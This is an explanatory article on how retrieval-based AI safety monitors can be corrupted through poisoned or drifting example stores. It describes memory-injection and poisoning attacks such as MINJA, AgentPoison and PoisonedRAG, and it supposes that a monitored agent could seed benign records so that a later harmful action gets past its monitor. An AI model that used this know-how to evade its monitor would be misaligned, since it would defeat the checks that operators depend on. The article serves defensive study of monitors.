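# Poisoning and drift of the example memories that safety monitors rely on

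## How does a safety monitor judge by stored examples?

A safety monitor is a program that judges whether the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system, or of the people using it, are safe. Many monitors are AI models themselves. Some of them judge a new case by searching a collection of past cases, called the store, for the most similar ones and basing the verdict on those. Each entry in the store is called a record and is typically a piece of text with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a sentence or two of reasoning.

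Such a monitor's verdicts depend on the examples in its store, which can become unreliable with or without an attacker. Someone may insert false records or alter good ones to change later verdicts, which security researchers call poisoning. Verdicts on the same kind of case may also shift gradually because the store or the incoming cases have changed, which is called drift.

### What a monitor does, and how it errs

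*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, includes a simple example of a safety monitor. Before the agent acts, the monitor receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, then classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. An allowed action goes ahead. Either of the other verdicts blocks the action, and the agent receives a short explanation and has to propose something else from the same point.

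Other monitors check actions after they happen. OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents reviews completed sessions and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

A monitor can err by allowing something harmful (a missed harm) or refusing something harmless (a false block). Papers on attacks often report the rate of missed harms as the attack success rate, and many call the rate of false blocks the false refusal rate. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that blocks everything misses no harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports both for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that does not use stored examples. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15% of the harmful cases and blocked 9% of the harmless ones. On AgentDojo, a test suite that uses planted instructions to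 try to hijack an agent, it missed 46% and blocked 10%. Meta built the classifier to recognise harmful content, which only partly helps it detect agents breaking rules.

### Why designers keep the examples outside the model

Llama Guard 3 holds everything it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To teach it a new kind of harm, developers have to collect and label examples, retrain the model and check the result. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts that delay at several days to weeks. The system it describes, which Meta built in 2024 on a language model that is now long out of date, keeps labelled examples in a searchable store. A new example takes effect there within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the index updates.

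With its original store of examples, Class-RAG scored 0.229 on a collection of image prompts unlike its training data. Adding 1,691 examples to the store raised the score to 0.791 without retraining. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a classifier ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. The test was favourable because many of the added examples came from another portion of the same collection and so were similar to the test prompts. However, an operator who has just seen the first few instances of a new abuse and expects more of the same is in roughly the same situation.

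Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, point out that retraining is also expensive to repeat for every new attack and can make a model lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Their system gives retrieved examples of refused attacks to the model that answers the user rather than to a separate monitor, but the search works the same way. Across three language models, four suitable examples brought the average success rate of new jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) below 10%. For two of the three jailbreaks tested, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the search to retrieve them almost every time, even from a pool of 50,000.

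A dozen records in a store of 50,000 can determine how a safety monitor judges a whole class of cases. This makes a store appealing, but it is also why it matters who writes to it.

### One judgment, step by step

The monitor first uses a separate embedding model to turn the new case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. The store already holds an embedding for every record, so the monitor only has to compare the new one with those.

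The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.96, a close match. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the result is 0 and the embeddings show no similarity between the two texts. Class-RAG uses straight-line distance instead, which ranks records in the same order as this formula whenever all the vectors have the same length.

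The monitor then retrieves the k records closest to the new case, where k is a number the designers fix in advance. In a large store it uses an approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons but occasionally misses one of the closest records.

Closeness in an embedding mostly reflects topic and wording. A question about how to recognise a phishing email and a request to write one may well be close together, though a monitor should treat them differently. Much of the engineering in these systems goes into making closeness better reflect the similarities that matter for safety.

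Monitors differ in how they make the final decision. Some take a vote over the labels of the retrieved records. In others, a language model reads the records alongside the new case and gives its own verdict.

### When the records vote

The social platform Xiaohongshu moderates posts with a system that uses voting. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the system on content that sets men and women against each other. A trained extractor first reduces each post, whether text, images, video or audio, to a short structured description. The description keeps the suspicious passages word for word and adds the core claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. The system then embeds this description instead of the raw post.

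Each record in CaseLaw holds the original content, the description, the embedding, the label, the reasons for the label and its own similarity threshold. For each new post, the system retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 records. A record's label counts as a vote only if the record's similarity to the post reaches its threshold, and the system picks the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it picks the one whose voting records are closer to the post on average. If no record reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator. The written reasons don't affect the vote and are used only for later auditing.

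The individual thresholds matter because some posts are harmful only by implication, and many innocent posts loosely resemble them. Designers give records of these harmful posts a high threshold, so that each record counts only when a new post matches it very closely.

An invented case with five neighbours shows the arithmetic. An office agent proposes to email a spreadsheet of unpaid invoices to an address outside the company, and the monitor retrieves these records:

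| Past case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract sent to a client's lawyer | allow | 0.91 | 0.80 | yes |
| Payroll file sent to a private address | block | 0.88 | 0.85 | yes |
| Invoice sent to a known supplier | allow | 0.86 | 0.80 | yes |
| Customer list sent to an unknown address | block | 0.84 | 0.82 | yes |
| Password-reset message sent outside the company | block | 0.79 | 0.83 | no |

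A simple majority of the five records would block the email, three to two. Under CaseLaw's rule, the last record is excluded because it falls below its threshold, which leaves two votes each. The allowing records have a higher mean similarity, (0.91 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.885, than the blocking records, (0.88 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.86, so the monitor allows the email. If the designers had set the last record's threshold at 0.79, the monitor would have blocked it.

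A single record usually has less influence among 16 neighbours than among fewer. Lu and colleagues found that raising k, the number of neighbours, from 4 to 16 increased the share of safe posts recognised as safe from 76% to 88%, and that raising it further helped little. The size of the store mattered more. Increasing it from 1,000 to 40,000 records raised the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.0 to 83.8 out of 100, averaged across the four risk levels. The full system recognised 88.3% of the safe test posts and 90.1% of the high-risk ones, counting any post it referred to a person as a failure.

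### When a language model reads the records

Class-RAG stores safe and unsafe examples separately. For each new prompt, it retrieves the two nearest examples of each kind, so the model always gets both, even when most of the nearby examples share one label. Each record consists of a prompt, a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label written by another language model. A version of Llama 3 that Meta trained for the task takes the four examples and the new prompt as input and outputs a single word. The monitor's score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe".

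Chen, Shen and colleagues tested how far such a model follows the stored examples and how far it relies on its own training. They swapped every label in the store, safe for unsafe and the reverse, deleted the explanations, and ran the test prompts again. The model then labelled 99.49% of the truly safe prompts as unsafe, but only 12.29% of the truly unsafe prompts as safe. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model, which had already memorised unsafe content.

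In a plain vote between two labels, the same swap would reverse every verdict. A model that reads the records can also draw on its training, which gives it some protection in at least one direction. False records pushed this model into false blocks far more easily than into missed harm. The protection is probably weaker than the 12% figure suggests, because the test prompts resembled the training data so closely that a comparable model with no store scored a perfect 1.000 on them. Where the model learned little in training, as with the unfamiliar image prompts, it has less knowledge to weigh against a misleading record.

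*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the reading approach to the behaviour of agents. It evaluates completed sessions, and its records contain reasoning as well as labels. A language model first tags each past session with its scenario (online shopping, say), the type of risk and the way the agent behaved. A clustering step then picks representative sessions, about a tenth of the collection. The model receives the human label for each of these and writes out the reasoning that leads to it. When a new session arrives, the system retrieves the eight records closest in content, re-ranks them by how well the scenario, risk and behaviour match, and shows the best three to the evaluator.

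On R-Judge, a set of agent sessions with human safety labels, this memory raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 81.2% to 96.1%. On a set of security cases, it raised the accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 49.7% to 81.0%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and a current model would start from a different baseline. The more lasting result is that nearly all of the benefit came from a few relevant records with sound reasoning attached. Gemini's accuracy was 82.8% with three random records instead of the three best matches, hardly better than with no memory. It was only 83.3% with well-matched records stripped of their reasoning, and it fell to 72.0% with the whole memory in the prompt at once. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit shrinks when the labels behind the reasoning are wrong.

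Lu and colleagues tested both approaches on their own posts and report an average precision of 84.6% for CaseLaw, which takes a vote among stored examples, and 79.5% for Class-RAG, which has a language model read them. But the extractor may explain much of that gap. In a separate test on 2,000 posts, they gave the same embedding model raw posts instead of structured descriptions, and precision on safe posts dropped from 85.6% to 66.0%. A better argument for voting is that anyone can recount the votes and see which records decided the result, whereas a language model may judge the same post differently on two occasions. The drawback is that when the stored labels are wrong, voting has no separate check that could correct the result.

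### Frozen stores and stores that grow

A store does not have to change while the monitor is running. AgentAuditor built its memory once from labelled sessions and did not update it afterwards. A fixed store can contain mistakes, but they stay the same over time. CaseLaw adds cases from the moderation logs to its store after people have audited a sample, and moderators can relabel records when policy changes.

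*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that adds records based on its own verdicts. It has two checkpoints. The first compares each incoming prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks in its store and also uses general descriptions of attack strategies, which some monitors store instead of individual cases. The second checks the model's response. If a prompt passes the first checkpoint but the second flags the response, the system marks the prompt for storage as a jailbreak without needing a person's approval.

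This method learns quickly. Starting from an empty store, the monitor caught 3.3% of jailbreaks at the first checkpoint and 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts. It learned to catch attacks built on a fixed template almost perfectly but did much worse on attacks that reword each prompt from scratch, as expected of a method that depends on resemblance. The complete system, with its store already filled from outside sources, wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts.

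That evidence is incomplete because the learning run used only jailbreak prompts, so no harmless prompt could enter the store by mistake. In ordinary use, most prompts are harmless, and every false alarm at the second checkpoint could add a record that makes the first checkpoint more likely to flag similar prompts later.

### The step that turns a verdict into a precedent

AI researchers had described this loop three decades earlier as case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers seeing another two weeks before with the same important symptoms, and works from that patient's diagnosis and treatment. They divide the process into a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

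A monitor retrieves by searching for the stored records nearest to the new case. It reuses those records by taking a vote among them or reading them. In simple classification, Aamodt and Plaza note, reusing means copying the old case's answer to the new one. Revising means finding out whether the answer was right and correcting it if not. Retaining means storing the case, with its answer, for future use.

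Revision is the hard step because it usually takes place outside the system. Somebody has to try the solution in the real world or ask an expert, and the result may be slow to arrive. It can take months to learn whether a medical treatment worked. Aamodt and Plaza allow a system to store a case in the meantime, provided it marks the case as not yet evaluated. A safety monitor gets less feedback than a physician does. Nobody learns whether an action it blocked would have done harm, and the damage from a harmful action it allowed may surface late or not at all. GuardrailAgent's second checkpoint stands in for revision, but it is one AI model's opinion of a response, with no outcome to test it against.

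If a system retains cases without revising them, its errors become precedents. Suppose the email with the unpaid invoices should have been blocked, but the monitor allowed it and stored that verdict as a new record labelled "allow". The next day the agent proposes nearly the same email. The new record is now the closest neighbour and pushes the password-reset case out of the top five. If the new record clears its threshold, the vote is three to two for allowing, and no tie-break is needed. The monitor may then store that verdict too, so verdicts on such emails can drift without anyone intending it. An attacker who gets the same record stored gets the same three-to-two vote.

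## Who can put records into the store or change those already there?

An attacker who wants the invoice email stored as "allow" needs a write path, which is any way to add a record to the store or change one already there. Only a few people can edit a store directly, but many more supply the material that records come from, such as labels, prompts or web pages.

### People who can edit the store

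Operators need direct access to the store, since quick correction is a main reason for keeping examples outside the model. When Xiaohongshu changes a policy, its moderators find the affected cases by embedding and keyword search, then correct the labels and written reasons, as Lu and colleagues describe. The text and embedding stay the same. An insider with that access could change "block" to "allow" and leave the rest of the record untouched, although anyone who checked the company's version history of label changes would see the edit.

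An insider could also change a threshold while leaving every label correct. In the invoice example, raising the password-reset record's threshold from 0.79 to 0.80 would be enough to let the email through.

Such an insider might want to let one kind of action through, hide past misuse or sabotage an employer. An operator may also have a commercial reason to loosen a monitor, because false blocks annoy customers. These motives are conjecture, but some evidence shows what the access can do. Chen, Shen and colleagues in effect tested an insider with full control when they swapped every label in Class-RAG's store. Class-RAG then flagged nearly all safe prompts.

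### Suppliers, labellers and reviewers

A new monitor has no judged cases of its own to use as examples, so its operator may take them from a public or purchased collection. Someone who corrupts that collection also corrupts the examples of every monitor that loads it, without needing access to the monitors themselves. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in an expert community's list of security risks, lists unverified data providers as one source of poisoned data, along with insiders, prompts and data seeding.

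The nearest experiment, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), tested poisoned preference data. Developers use this data, which records which of two answers people preferred, to train language models. The aim was to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen entity, such as a company. When the aim was praise, the trained models answered as intended on at least 95% of test prompts for every entity on one dataset and for four of six on another. Negative opinions were harder to produce. These rates don't carry over to a store, where a bad record has no effect until the monitor retrieves it, but the experiment does show that a data supplier can manipulate a model without touching the finished system.

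Labellers have a similar position inside the organisation. *Workerville* (2026) evaluates agents with three AI judges that compare each new session with examples that people have labelled and reviewed. One judge looks for information crossing an authorisation boundary, one for high-risk operations, and one for work that departs from what the person asked for. Judging from the design, a labeller who kept marking leaks to contractors as authorised would change what the first judge treats as authorised in every similar session. The labeller could do this through bias or a misread guideline as easily as through malice.

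Reviewers limit what enters the store, but they check only a sample of the labels. At Xiaohongshu, 20 senior moderators labelled the first cases, and colleagues who could not see the original labels rechecked a random 10%. Later cases wait in a separate repository, and a batch can enter the store only if moderators agree with at least 95% of the labels they sample.

Suppose moderators audit 100 records from a batch of 1,000 that contains 12 planted records and is otherwise correct. They would fail the batch only if they drew at least six of the planted records. On average they would draw 1.2, and the chance of drawing six or more is about one in two thousand. The audit catches general carelessness well but is much weaker against a dozen deliberate errors on one topic, which may be all an attacker needs.

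### Users

A user with only an ordinary account may be able to add records to the store, because any prompt or post that a monitor judges may become one. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that turns each successful attack into a general rule and applies it to later inputs from anyone. GuardrailAgent also stores prompts that its second checkpoint flags.

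The damage a user can do depends on which records the monitor adds to the store. Both of these defences learn only from attacks, so a user can give them new reasons to block but hardly any to allow. The likely result is that other people are wrongly blocked. To make a monitor miss harm, a user would probably need a way to add records labelled "safe", such as successful appeals or corrected false alarms. A group might also report a rival's harmless posts in bulk so that the monitor learns to block them. Poisoning through reports and appeals is plausible, but only reasoning and experiments with a different kind of feedback support it.

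*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which one user with no special privileges prompted a model until it happened to produce the answers the user wanted, then upvoted those and downvoted others. After the model trained on the votes, its behaviour changed for all users. The method planted false facts and fake financial news and made the model more likely to write insecure code.

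An attack called MINJA plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider this unrealistic for a personal assistant in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, since the attacker would need the owner's login. This objection is weaker for a monitor that guards a public chatbot and learns from all its users in one shared store.

### Outsiders whose text an agent reads

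A person with no account can still write something that an agent will read. If the agent's session later becomes a record, the outsider's text helped shape that record.

Torres and colleagues tested email attacks on assistants that keep a long-term memory. They distinguish internal adversaries, such as employees and vendors, from external ones who know only what is public. Both send a message that looks routine but contains hidden instructions, and insiders can make it more convincing by mentioning real colleagues and projects. The attackers aim to plant false information, extract private data, have the agent secretly report on its user, or push the agent beyond its permitted tasks. Averaged over five agent designs and four language models, the planted content entered memory about 98% of the time, and the rate at which it later took effect was about 60%.

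Companies already try something similar for profit. In February 2026, Microsoft reported 50 memory-poisoning attempts involving 31 companies over 60 days, according to Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning*. The attempts were meant to bias AI assistants' recommendations.

An outsider can influence a monitor's store through the agent that the monitor supervises. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) staged an attack on an agent without touching the store of its defence, SED. They showed that SED learned an overly broad rule from the attack and then refused legitimate requests.

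### Four channels and nine weaknesses

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of the outsider's options. It covers attackers who can only place text where an agent will read it, and excludes insiders, users and stores that several users share. It identifies four channels through which an agent writes to its own memory. The study deals with general-purpose agents, so the last column of the table adds an invented equivalent for a safety monitor.

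| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | Equivalent in a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command in the incoming text | The command itself | Text in a case asks the monitor to save it as a false alarm |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit the developer's rule on what to save | The model's judgment | The monitor saves cases it finds instructive |
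| Compaction | A memory limit or the end of a session | The model's summary | The monitor condenses many past cases into a few |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task, a correction or a recovery from an error | The model's judgment that the steps are reusable | The monitor distils a rule from an attack |

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the language model, which may follow instructions in text it should treat only as information, and which loses track of where a statement came from when several sources share its input. Developers' prompts add two more when they set vague criteria, such as "save important information", or ask for summaries without separating trusted sources from untrusted ones.

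The other five lie in the surrounding system. Nothing checks a record after the decision to save it and before it is stored. Text from every source shares one context. An outsider can make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the planted text is still present. Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent stores it. An agent that refines its own procedures may treat a planted step as proven because it ran without an error, then build further steps around it.

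Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 test cases. After each task they checked whether the planted instruction was in the agent's memory. Then they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether a successfully planted record influenced the response.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction entered memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored instruction influenced a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

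If we multiply the two rates for each class of attack and average the results, the chance of complete success is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves information more readily and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls the search tool. The two differed most on plausible false facts that contained no command, such as an invented network policy in an IT document. HERMES stored these 64.5% of the time and OpenClaw 8.3%.

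Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. They tested only two agents, both running on the language model GPT-OSS-120B, so their results can't show how much each design choice contributes, but the explanation fits how the systems work. A monitor that judges by examples has to search its store for every case, so its designers can restrict what it writes to reduce this risk, but they can't make it retrieve only occasionally.

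### The models that write records, and the system they watch

In many recent monitors, language models write the records. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard in which each record contains conditions for blocking one kind of attack and for allowing harmless requests that resemble it. After an interaction, one model decides whether to create, update or delete a record, or to do nothing, and another writes the text. A conventional program then rejects records that have the wrong format, duplicate an existing one or exceed the store's capacity, but it doesn't check whether the conditions are right. The first model's power to delete records also matters, because removing a good record can change a verdict as much as adding a bad one.

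These models are meant to record useful lessons, but even without a hostile aim they sometimes record wrong ones. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge labelled some legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, and that the defence learned restrictive rules from these mistakes with no attacker present. The published evaluation of SED missed this risk because it used the benchmark's answer key to choose which sessions to learn from. A deployed monitor has no answer key, so Noor and Jiang let the judge choose.

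The monitored AI system supplies the sessions that all these models work from. In the staged attack, the agent was tricked by a hidden instruction and had no plan to mislead the defence. An agent that wanted to get past its monitor could behave well in many sessions that resembled a harmful action it intended to take later, so that the monitor accumulated "allow" records for cases similar to that action. The agent would need to know roughly how the monitor learns and to keep the plan going across sessions. This possibility follows from the design of the store, but neither Noor and Jiang nor Choi and colleagues tested such an agent.

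### Control over content, evidence and scope

The parties also differ in how much of the record they control. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates the points at which someone can interfere while an agent turns experience into memory. The three most useful for describing attacks on monitors are content, evidence and scope, and the office agent that emails spreadsheets can illustrate each.

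Someone with control over content decides what the finished record says. For example, an insider could write "unpaid invoices sent to an unknown address: allow" directly into the store.

An attacker who controls the evidence supplies the experience that the system uses to write its own records. For example, an outsider forges several replies in which the finance department appears to approve such emails. The model that writes the records reads the exchange and stores "allow", which would be reasonable if the replies were real.

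Someone who controls the scope of the records can mislead the monitor even if every experience is genuine. Suppose the agent has safely sent invoices to the company's accountants ten times. If the surrounding details don't show that the accountants' contract made this safe, the monitor may learn that financial spreadsheets can go to anyone outside the company.

*MemForm* adds two kinds of control, over which experiences the system keeps and over the order in which it processes them. A record-keeper with room for only five cases could keep the five harmless ones. In a system that repeatedly revises one rule, the same five cases may produce a different rule if the exceptions come first instead of last.

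Pan and colleagues tested six language models on simulated agent decisions. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both with no memory and with a clean one, then measured how often the poisoned memory led it to the wrong answer. The results for multiple-choice questions were:

| Control over | Lowest rate among the six models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 20.4% | 90.6% |
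| Evidence | 19.1% | 78.5% |
| Scope | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Selection | 52.4% | 84.3% |
| Order | 37.1% | 95.1% |

In every row, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 5 and most often against Gemini 3.7 Flash. For Claude, true experiences with a misleading scope or selection did more damage than false content or forged evidence. That ordering is not firm, because when Claude answered in its own words, false content succeeded 58.0% of the time and misleading scope 52.9%. Even so, the scope and selection results mean that checking only whether each experience really happened would miss many successful attacks.

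A voting monitor is similarly sensitive to which cases are selected for its store. Lu and colleagues kept CaseLaw's store at the same size but changed the mix of labels. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A supplier could create that imbalance using only correctly labelled cases.

Pan and colleagues gave the attacker each kind of control and did not test how hard that control would be to get. Forging evidence may be difficult in practice. Noor and Jiang tried to fool SED's judge with forged evidence and failed in the settings they tested.

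### The OWASP entries

OWASP covers this problem in two lists. One, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), was released in December 2025 and includes an entry called ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes this as poisoning searchable stores, memory or a model's current context to plant false knowledge, bias reasoning or trigger hidden behaviour. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* also mentions drift from many small corruptions and the spread of contaminated memory between cooperating agents.

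ASI06 is about persistence. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry asks what happens when an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. The article's example is MemoryTrap, a vulnerability Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code, through which a routine developer workflow could leave behind a lasting malicious instruction.

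The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses deals with the searchable database. It covers poisoning, unauthorised access, the recovery of private text from embeddings, and leaks between customers who share a database. It calls for strict separation between groups of users, which also matters for poisoning because, if a vendor runs one store for many clients, one client's bad labels could change the monitor's verdicts for another. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the entry kept the same scope but moved from eighth to ninth place in the list that OWASP (2026) published in August. That ranking is poor evidence of how often anyone attacks a monitor's store, because it covers AI applications in general and rests mainly on a community vote, checked against a collection of recorded incidents.

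| Party | Write path | Access needed | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and insiders | Direct edits to records, labels or thresholds | Permission to edit the store | Let certain actions through, hide misuse, sabotage, or reduce false blocks |
| Suppliers of example sets | Records that the operator loads | Control of a collection the operator trusts | Influence many monitors at once |
| Labellers and reviewers | Labels and approvals | An assigned role | Shift a boundary; often simple error or bias |
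| Users | Prompts, posts, reports and appeals | An ordinary account | Get harmful requests allowed, or other people's harmless ones blocked |
| Outsiders | Web pages, emails and documents in an agent's sessions | A place where the agent will read their text | Cause refusals, redirect the agent, extract data or gain commercially |
| Language models that judge and write | Verdicts, summaries, rules and deletions | A built-in role in the monitor | None of their own; they make mistakes or pass on someone else's |
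| The monitored AI system | Its own behaviour, which becomes the material for records | A monitor that learns from its sessions | Usually none; possibly to get later harmful actions allowed |

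## What must a planted record do before it changes a verdict?

An attacker who has found a write path can change a verdict only if three more steps all succeed. Suppose an outsider wants an office agent's monitor to allow an email that sends unpaid invoices to a stranger. First, the store has to accept a record that labels such emails "allow". When the monitor checks the harmful email, the search then has to retrieve that record from among thousands of others. Finally, the monitor has to follow the record and give a verdict it would not have given without it.

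### Multiplying the chances

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of three probabilities, each of which counts only the attempts that got through the step before:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(followed, if written and retrieved)

In a hypothetical example, an attacker tries to plant a record 100 times, each time against a fresh copy of the same monitor. The store accepts the record in 40 attempts. In 30 of those 40, the search retrieves it when the harmful email arrives, and in 12 of those 30 the monitor changes its verdict. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall success rate, 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 successes in 100 attempts.

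Multiplying the rates works even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate is conditional on the steps before it. The search retrieved the record in 30% of all attempts, but using that figure in place of the conditional 75% would count the failures to store the record twice and give 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.048.

An attack can't succeed more often than its least likely step. If only 40% of the attacker's records get into the store, the attack can't succeed more than 40% of the time, however convincing the records are. If the attack depends on several records, the "written" step succeeds only when enough of them get in.

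### Retrieved but not followed

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out what a planted text must do to be retrieved and followed in a question-answering system that uses retrieval-augmented generation. In such a system, a search finds relevant texts in a database and a language model uses them to write the answer. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the database. Each text must be similar enough to the question to reach the top of the search results. It must also lead the model to the false answer when the model reads that text alone. The researchers reasoned that such a text would probably also work when the model reads it alongside others.

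A planted text must be retrieved by the search and then lead the model to the false answer, and these aims can conflict. A copy of the question would be the closest match in the search, but it contains no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each planted text in two parts, one for the search and one for the model. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the system retrieved the five closest texts for each question. Google's PaLM 2, a model from 2023, gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker in this test could not read the database or query either the search or the model.

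Their comparison with other kinds of planted text separates the two conditions:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned for the search | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| Plain false information | 48% | 69% |
| Text built for both conditions | 96% | 97% |

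Nothing was done to help the plain false information reach the top of the results, but it was about the right subject, and that was often enough. On another collection of questions, it succeeded every time. A mistaken record written in good faith could meet both conditions in the same way. A year later, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) was limited to a single text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks.

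*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that imitate stored examples of past work. The attacker can add records directly and insert a short trigger phrase into the request. An optimisation procedure picks a phrase that moves any request containing it to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the planted records are the nearest neighbours. Requests without the phrase retrieve ordinary records, and accuracy on these requests fell by only 0.74% on average.

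The experiments planted only 20 records among about 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent and 2 among 700 for an agent that handles health records. Averaged over the agents, models and search methods, every retrieved record was planted in 81.2% of tests. In those tests, the agent chose the attacker's intended action 59.4% of the time. The final harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests.

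Multiplying the first two figures gives 48%, well short of 62.6%. The chain rule still holds, but these three figures don't measure the probabilities it multiplies. Retrieval counted as a success only if all the retrieved records were bad, although one or two might be enough to do harm. Harm could also occur without the attacker's intended action. In one configuration of the health-records agent, running on Llama 3, the intended action followed retrieval only 21.5% of the time, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 65.6% of tests.

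The success rate for one step of an attack is easy to mistake for the rate for the whole attack. The abstract of *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues) gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which fits the paper's retrieval rate but not its end-to-end rate. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, reports that the attack has 62% end-to-end success with one planted record, but *AgentPoison* gives 62% as the retrieval rate for a single record.

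### Written through ordinary queries

Both of those attacks assume the bad records are already in the store. MINJA, which Torres and colleagues thought unrealistic for a personal assistant, also covers how the records get there. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with an ordinary account on an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker can't edit that memory directly or tamper with anyone else's requests.

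In the health-records version, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker's queries include extra text that leads the agent to reason from the first patient to the second. The agent stores each query with its own reasoning. Over several rounds, the attacker gradually removes the extra text, while the earlier records keep the agent reasoning in the same way. The last records pair a normal-looking question with bad reasoning, so a later question from someone else is likely to retrieve them.

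Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, mixing 10 to 15 attack queries with 30 to 50 harmless ones in random order. On average, 98.2% of attack queries produced the intended bad reasoning, and the rate was above 95% in all six combinations of agent, model and dataset. The planted records later misled the agent on an average of 76.8% of test queries. This rate varied from 57.0% to 98.9% and exceeded 70% in three of the six combinations.

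The first rate is near-perfect in large part because of how these agents store records. The health-records and question-answering agents kept every completed query. The shopping agent kept only queries carried out correctly, but it let the user judge that, and here the user was the attacker. A monitor whose operator audits new records would be much harder to attack at this step.

### Competition from legitimate records

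MINJA's memory banks started with four records or none, whereas a deployed system has usually built up a long history. Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 while keeping the number of attack queries fixed. Attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital data, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it barely changed on the shopping tasks. They suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and similar across patients, so harmless records compete with planted ones for places in the search results.

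In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-records agent. They argue that the original result, which they summarise as over 95% injection success and over 70% attack success on most datasets, came from idealised conditions. They used 50 differently worded versions of the attack. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, four on general health questions and two about the targeted patient, success dropped to about 7% and 0%.

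Retrieving more records brought some of it back. With six legitimate records and four attack queries instead of two, the results were:

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

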